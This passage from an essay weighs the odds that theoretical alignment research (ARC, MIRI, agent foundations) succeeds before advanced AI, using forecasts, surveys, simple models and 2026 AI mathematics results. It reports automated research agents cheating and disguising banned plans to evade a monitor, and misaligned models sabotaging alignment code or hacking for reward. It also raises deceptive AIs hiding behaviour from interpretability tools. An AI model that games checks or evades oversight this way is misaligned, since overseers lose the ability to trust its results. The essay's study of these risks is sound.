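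One participant had distinguished three degrees of success. An estimator might work only for finite objects such as circuits, it might also handle general statements, such as claims about all whole numbers, but take too long to run, or it might handle both efficiently. ARC might need the third for its ambitious alignment plans. The resolution is evidence against quick success on the original problem. But ARC has since made matching sampling its main target, so the result doesn't settle whether it can reach its present goals.

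The person who wrote the 26% question also wrote Manifold's *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research*, which had 163 traders and resolved NO. This question is one of the few forecasts about a whole alignment programme with a known result, though OpenAI's project was not theoretical work of the kind that MIRI and ARC do.

On Manifold, traders have also bet on how one forecaster will later judge Wentworth's natural abstractions programme. The forecaster was excited about it at first, but by the time they opened the market, they thought it had slowed down or got stuck. They also suspected that people would have to change the structure of neural networks to extract abstractions from them, in which case the abstractions might not be as natural as the theory requires. Betting on one person's later opinion avoids having to define success, but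 traders must predict that person's taste as well as how the research will turn out.

Forecasters on Metaculus, another forecasting site, were much more pessimistic about a broader question. In December 2024, 212 forecasts in Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved* had a median of 1% and a mean of 4.5%. The deadline in that question is the creation of "weak" artificial general intelligence. The mean is higher because a minority gave much larger figures. Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines* explains that the control problem includes alignment and other approaches, such as constraining what an AI can do. Anyone who gives all of these together a 1% chance should give theory alone at most 1%. But weak general intelligence could arrive well before broadly superhuman AI, so the 1% doesn't contradict Christiano's 10%.

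In a much busier market, Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, traders assume that things go well and bet on the reason. When 559 people had traded, the favourite, at 17%, was that something like training an AI on human data and rewarding it for being nice "just works". Prosaic alignment turning out easier than Yudkowsky predicts was second, at 15%, followed by AI doing the alignment research, at 13%. None of the leading options mentions theory, though it could contribute to a new kind of AI that is much easier to align (9%) or to a long delay filled with desperate alignment work (5%). These prices are conditional on a good outcome, so they don't estimate the overall chance of either.

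The prices were also unstable. By the time Manifold had 593 traders on the question, the option that progress is naturally slow enough for safe experimentation had risen from 8% to 18%, and easy prosaic alignment had fallen from 15% to 9%. At the earlier point, a joke option, that reality is impressed by arguments listing many ways for things to go well, stood at 3%, above several serious ones. The market doesn't close until 2200, so traders have little to gain from correcting a bad price.

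The rules of Manifold's market *If a huge alignment effort is part of the reason* list agent foundations as an example of an effort that would count if it had "worked perfectly". The market's four traders gave a 58% chance that a huge alignment effort would involve something other than deep learning. That figure assumes both a good outcome and such an effort, so it is not an estimate of the chance that agent foundations succeeds.

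### Surveys of researchers

In the most relevant survey, the company AE Studio questioned about 125 alignment researchers in spring 2024. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that respondents generally did not think the field was on track to solve alignment before general AI. They were most excited about evaluating models and studying their inner workings, then about prosaic methods, and then about plans to have AI solve the problem. They were least excited about theoretical approaches.

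This is a ranking of how promising the approaches seem, on scales from "very unpromising" to "very promising". A researcher who put theory last could still give it a higher chance of solving alignment in time (say 10%) than one who put it first (say 1%). The theory category was also broad, including both corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction) and designs that people could prove safe.

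AE Studio found its respondents mostly by posting on LessWrong, and about 60% had been in the field for less than two years. Some respondents named their employers, and neither MIRI nor ARC is on the list. Berg and colleagues warned against concluding that people should stop doing theory. They had an interest in saying so, because they thought their own favoured approaches would probably fall into the unpopular category.

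Two surveys from 2026 reported no results on theory. One of them, *Survey of AI safety leaders*, covers 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk. Their median chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Their median date for an even chance of general AI, a rough deadline for theory, was 2033. Only 15% of respondents included technical safety research of any kind when asked to choose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources.

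For *What is the alignment community thinking*, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning polled a panel of 14 researchers and collected 1,444 public votes on 15 statements, an average of about 96 per statement. In a result with some bearing on ARC, 84% of the public voters on one statement agreed that deceptive AIs would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that examine their inner workings. The panel was nearly evenly divided. One member expected the problem only if developers trained models hard against such tools or gave an AI great influence over training, including the training of its successors. ARC wants to train models against its estimates, though its methods differ from most existing tools. The panel was unusual because about half its members worked mainly on animals, digital minds or extreme suffering.

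### Why the figures are unreliable

People can make almost any outcome look improbable by listing many steps it supposedly requires and multiplying a probability for each. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy" in his notes on the okay-outcome market at Manifold. One forecast, for example, put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 at 0.4% by multiplying a long series of probabilities between 16% and 95%. A critic compared this to putting the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average at 1/2⁵, or about 3%, because each has an even chance of being above its own average. If the quantities follow bell curves, the right answer is 50%, because high values can make up for low ones.

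The forecasters replied that they had estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded. That is the correct way to multiply probabilities, but it is easy to get wrong. Suppose (all numbers invented) that advanced AI is equally likely to come early or late:

| | AI comes early | AI comes late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRAD matures in time | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| A mature HRAD helps | 4% | 16% | 10% |
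| Both | 0.4% | 8% | 4.2% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 3%, which is too low because it treats the two chances as independent. The theory is more likely both to be ready and to apply if AI comes late, since there would be more time for mathematics and the AI may look less like the machine learning of 2017.

The same problem came up in a survey meant to supply numbers for an economic model of AI risk. One respondent objected to treating a reliable test for misalignment and a solution to it as unrelated, since both would probably depend on the same tools for seeing inside AI systems.

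Listing many routes to success has the opposite effect. Christiano argues that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising as ARC, some of them would succeed. If ten independent projects each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If all ten depend on the same discovery, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance is only 10%.

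The figures are also very rough. Most are round numbers such as 5%, 10% or 50%, so a difference between 8% and 10% is not meaningful. If Christiano's 10% could as easily have been 5% or 20%, his 2% reduction in risk could be roughly 1% or 4%, with the other steps unchanged.

Few people have made such estimates, and they influence one another. Dewey's figures, for example, owe something to both Christiano and MIRI. If n people's errors have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their estimates reduces error only as much as averaging

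n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent estimates. For ten people and a correlation of 0.5 (an invented value), that is fewer than two.

Critics of the 2026 leaders' survey described a similar problem. One complained that the organizers had invited people partly for their beliefs, given them essays by central figures, and then presented their answers as the views of the field's leaders. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays, but accepted that the effect was real.

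Hardly any of the estimates can be checked against a result. A single failure would not show that Christiano's 10% was wrong, and ten independent programmes that each had a 10% chance of success would all fail 35% of the time. The same people's shorter-term predictions are easier to check, and the results are mixed. Soares got the early progress he had hoped for, while Wentworth missed his target for algorithms and lost most of his hope for a change across the field.

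## Time left, and AI systems that do theory

P(M), the chance that researchers complete a theory before the deadline, depends on how fast they work and how long they have. MIRI lost hope in its own theory work partly because it expected to have little time. But in 2026 AI systems began to solve well-known open problems in mathematics and to do some alignment research. If AI can speed up theory work enough, a short deadline matters less.

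### A constant yearly chance

Suppose, purely for illustration, that researchers have a 2% chance of completing a theory in any given year, however the earlier years went. Their chance of completing it within T years is

P(M) = 1 − 0.98^T

The chance of success is about 33% over 20 years and about 10% over five. If AI lets researchers work four times as fast, they can do 20 years of work in five, and the chance returns to 33%. Someone who used to expect to have 20 years left and now expects five should therefore cut P(M) by about 70%, unless they also expect research to speed up.

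In the model, a theory is as likely to arrive in the first year as in the twentieth, but most theories need several discoveries, made one after another. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a theory needs two, and that researchers have a 6% chance each year of making whichever comes next. They would finish within 20 years about 34% of the time, almost the same as before, but within five years only about 3% of the time. A short deadline lowers the chance of success more when a theory is still several steps from completion.

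The model also uses a known, fixed yearly chance of success. If there is an even chance that no adequate theory exists, P(M) cannot exceed 50%, however fast anyone works. Each year without success should also slightly lower the estimate for the next year.

### How the deadline has moved

The forecasts below date from 2021 to 2026. The last is from *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 essay by someone who has followed the field since 2009. The last column applies the invented 2% to each forecast.

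| Who and when | Time left | Date implied | P(M) at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth, 2021 | 10–15 years | 2031–2036 | 18–26% |
| MIRI's researchers, 2023 (median) | 9 years | 2032 | 17% |
| Wentworth, end of 2024, if reasoning models did not lead to self-improving AI | about 10 years | about 2034 | 18% |
| Wentworth, end of 2024, if they did | 2–3 years | 2026–2027 | 4–6% |
| Leaders' survey, 2026 (median) | about 7 years | 2033 | 13% |
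| *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, 2026 | 5–20 years | 2031–2046 | 10–33% |

Apart from Wentworth's faster case, the expected date for advanced AI has stayed in the early to middle 2030s since 2021. The time left has shrunk from 10–15 years to about seven mostly because years have passed. The comparison is rough because the forecasts come from different people who define advanced AI differently, though Wentworth's own slower forecast follows the same pattern.

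Christiano seems to expect advanced AI sooner than he used to. He once gave a 40% chance of advanced AI by 2040, and in 2026 he expected AI progress to become much faster within a year or two. Among the longer estimates, Kosoy has said that more than 15 years probably remain.

For someone who thinks five years and 20 years are equally likely, the chance of success at an unchanged pace averages out to about 21%. More than three quarters of that comes from the 20-year case, in which the slower forecasters are right.

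### The claim that alignment is 10–20% done

The essay also estimates how much of the work is finished. Its author had AI models estimate how many person-years had gone into alignment and into some famous projects.

| Project | Person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | 15,000–30,000 | about 200 years |
| Rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years |
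| P versus NP, still unsolved | 3,000–6,000 | 55 years |
| AI safety and alignment, so far | 3,600–27,000 | 25 years |

He then asked how far the other projects had got after a similar amount of work. By about 1870, after roughly 3,600 person-years, people working on steam safety had good safety valves and knew the first two laws of thermodynamics. Rocketry reached 27,000 person-years around 1954, when an American test missile had flown 200 miles and most informed people thought a crewed moon landing was decades away. He judged alignment less advanced than steam safety was at that stage, but more advanced than rocketry was.

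This comparison leaves a very wide range, because the Apollo effort was over 100 times larger than the steam effort. Separately, he has what he calls a gut feeling that alignment is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% if one leaves out the detailed, laborious work that AI might soon do under supervision. If 10% is right, his central estimate of 10,000 person-years so far implies a total of 100,000.

The field has been growing by about 20% a year. At that rate, in five years it will have done about 2.5 times as much work as it has now, which would make alignment 25% complete, or 50% by the more generous count. If growth rose to 50% a year immediately, the figures would be 40% and 80%. He concludes that alignment is not on track to be finished in time.

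These figures are shares of the work needed to align language models by any method, not chances of success. He counts most current research as progress because he doubts that alignment depends on the kind of abstract breakthrough that agent foundations might produce. Someone who thinks it does would put the share much lower and would find P versus NP a closer comparison, since few people can work on that problem and extra money would not help much.

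### AI that proves theorems

In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine called the result the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

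On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open maths problems. The average solution took as much computing power as about three hours of reasoning with the company's public models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Before the release, Timothy Gowers had said that AI went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to near that of a top researcher within the year, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*.

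Much of this work is still unchecked. Only 127 of the 372 problems came with a computer-checkable proof. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

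The share of main results with a Lean proof later reached about 42%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until other people can use the model.

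Even if many of the unchecked proofs fail, the checked ones are strong evidence that AI can do research-level mathematics. It is less clear how much this helps a theory of alignment, partly because OpenAI's agents got results on about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems they were set. A theory may depend on particular conjectures, whereas a company can publish whatever its model solves. If a theory depended on two conjectures about as hard as OpenAI's problems, and AI had an independent 9% chance of proving each, the chance of proving both would be less than 1%.

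### Whether definitions are the bottleneck

Many of AI's greatest mathematical successes have been answers to problems that Erdős had posed. Alignment theorists often lack a precisely stated problem. Once Garrabrant and colleagues had defined a logical inductor as a reasoner that no efficient trader can exploit, they could ask precisely whether any algorithm met the definition, and an AI of 2026 might well have answered that question. Getting the definition itself from an AI would have been harder, because nobody could have written down exactly what counted as a right answer.

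If AI speeds up only one part of research, the other parts limit the overall gain. Let p be the share of researchers' time that goes into proofs, and s the factor by which AI speeds up proofs. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose AI makes proofs ten times faster. If proofs take 30% of researchers' time, research goes only about 1.4 times as fast, and the 10% chance over five years rises to about 13%. If they take 80%, research goes about 3.6 times as fast and the chance rises to about 30%. Even instant proofs would give a fourfold speed-up only if they had been taking up three quarters of the time. (All the inputs are invented.)

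But proofs also help people choose definitions. Researchers test a definition by working out its consequences, and an AI that finds a counterexample in an afternoon can spare them a year of work on a bad one. A realistic p should include that testing, so it may be well above the share of time spent on final proofs.

AI may also be starting to choose questions. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected the model itself had posed some of the questions in OpenAI's October release, because they were so specific or ran against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, AI can find good questions in fields with well-developed concepts, which is still easier than inventing the concepts for a new field. According to *Scientific American*, experts found that two of the most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI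 paper of nearly 250 pages used ideas from recent mathematical literature without proper credit. AI would have much less literature to draw on for a theory of agency.

Winer's overview for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) lets readers compare the problems ARC can state precisely with those it cannot.

| Part of ARC's plan | How ready it is to hand to someone else |
|---|---|
| Estimators for new kinds of network | Ready; Winer calls this work extremely parallelizable |
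| Describing the structure that training adds | Not ready; ARC has no complete list of types of structure and no settled way to encode them |
| Handling real-world data | Definite technical questions, but they need too much background to hand out yet |
| Deciding what to align a model to | Not ready; few people know enough about both ARC's methods and alignment |
| Detecting good results obtained for the wrong reason | Not ready; Winer says he cannot begin to explain how it would work |

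AI is therefore most likely to help with the estimators, where ARC has already made the most progress. Even there, the lack of a definition of "mechanistic" could cause trouble. Winer's rules forbid building a very complicated object out of a network and then estimating its behaviour from samples, but an AI rewarded for accurate estimates might do this in a form that is hard to recognize as sampling. Without a definition that a computer can check, somebody at ARC would have to inspect each method.

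### AI that does alignment research

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested AI on a different kind of alignment work as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They chose ten ways in which models misbehave, such as deception and flattery, and set five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to work on each. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method and used it on a small model for about 30 minutes. It then saw the model's scores on several tests and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score on each test was the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

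(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

For all ten problems, the agents' top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Experienced safety researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on each, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. The winning methods may also have made the models worse at following instructions. Scores for this fell in all ten cases, by around ten points in half of them, though each drop was within the margin of error.

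The agents could make progress because every attempt received a score. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise, and most agent foundations research is of that kind. The agents also tended to settle on the leading method in the literature. In the work on flattery, 98% of their proposals were versions of one existing approach.

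Researchers can also score ARC's estimators by comparing their estimates with the true values on small networks. Agents like these could plausibly search for better estimators. But a monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in some of these they had disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. An agent searching for estimators could cheat in the same way by hiding its use of sampling.

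This kind of automation may lower N, the chance that only theory would suffice, more than it raises M. If agents can easily remove the misbehaviour that tests detect, prosaic methods will solve more of the problem. Those methods may still not suffice, because agents cannot work on a failure that nobody has learned to measure. Chen and colleagues also expect some harder failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days, which would make each experiment slow. Alignment could then improve more slowly than AI's other abilities, which are easier to test.

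### Leaving the theory to later AI

If AI will soon do research far faster than people, there may be little point in people doing the theory now. Shulman argued something similar over a decade ago, calculating that fast AI systems could repeat 50 years of human safety research in under a month. Leike has the same hope, and plans to align an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and then let it do the rest. AI can also be cheaper, since Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run an agent and $150 an hour for a human researcher.

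The yearly model shows what this argument depends on. Suppose AI that can do theory arrives in five years and the deadline comes one year later. People can work at the normal pace until then or do nothing.

| Speed of research in the final year (invented) | P(M) if people work on theory now | P(M) if they wait | Gain from working now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times normal | 17% | 8% | 9 points |
| 100 times normal | 88% | 87% | 1 point |

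Five years of human work more than doubles the chance that theory solves alignment in time if AI makes research four times faster, but barely changes it if AI makes research 100 times faster.

Christiano gives no multiple, but he expects something closer to the fourfold case than the hundredfold one, at least if existing alignment methods are breaking down. He thinks AI will then be speeding up many things but won't be capable enough to replace people, so he doesn't expect its help to make preparation unnecessary. Its strategic and conceptual work may still be "slop" that does well only by short-term measures. People would have to make the hard decisions themselves while immediate threats took up most of their attention. Even very capable AI systems may struggle to divide one project among many copies and finish it within months, and people may not understand an AI's solution in an unfamiliar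 field quickly enough to trust it.

He also doubts that people would learn much by waiting to see how existing methods fail. A model that hacks another company to get a reward already shows the problem, and one that tried to overthrow a government for the same reason would only show the same problem in a more capable model.

The October manuscripts partly support his worry about attention, because mathematicians will probably need years to work out what the papers contain. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. But the colleague could tell whether the argument was valid without understanding it, provided that it had a Lean proof and he could read the theorem's statement.

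*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* argues against asking an imperfectly aligned AI to finish solving alignment, and points out that researchers have already seen misaligned models sabotage code meant for alignment research. Mathematics is safer to delegate than most alignment research because a dishonest AI cannot get a false theorem past a sound proof checker. Such an AI could still propose a definition that leaves out the dangerous case, and the checker would not detect the omission.

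ARC's plan combines the two approaches. Its researchers already use AI extensively, and it is hiring someone to build better tools, get computing power and automate as much of its work as possible. Until AI can do more of the work, human work is most valuable where it turns a vague aim into a precise problem, because AI can work on that problem later and people can check the answer. ARC has more of these problems ready than most of agent foundations does. It can already ask an AI for a better estimator for a given network, while Wentworth and Lorell were still looking for their next starting point in 2025.
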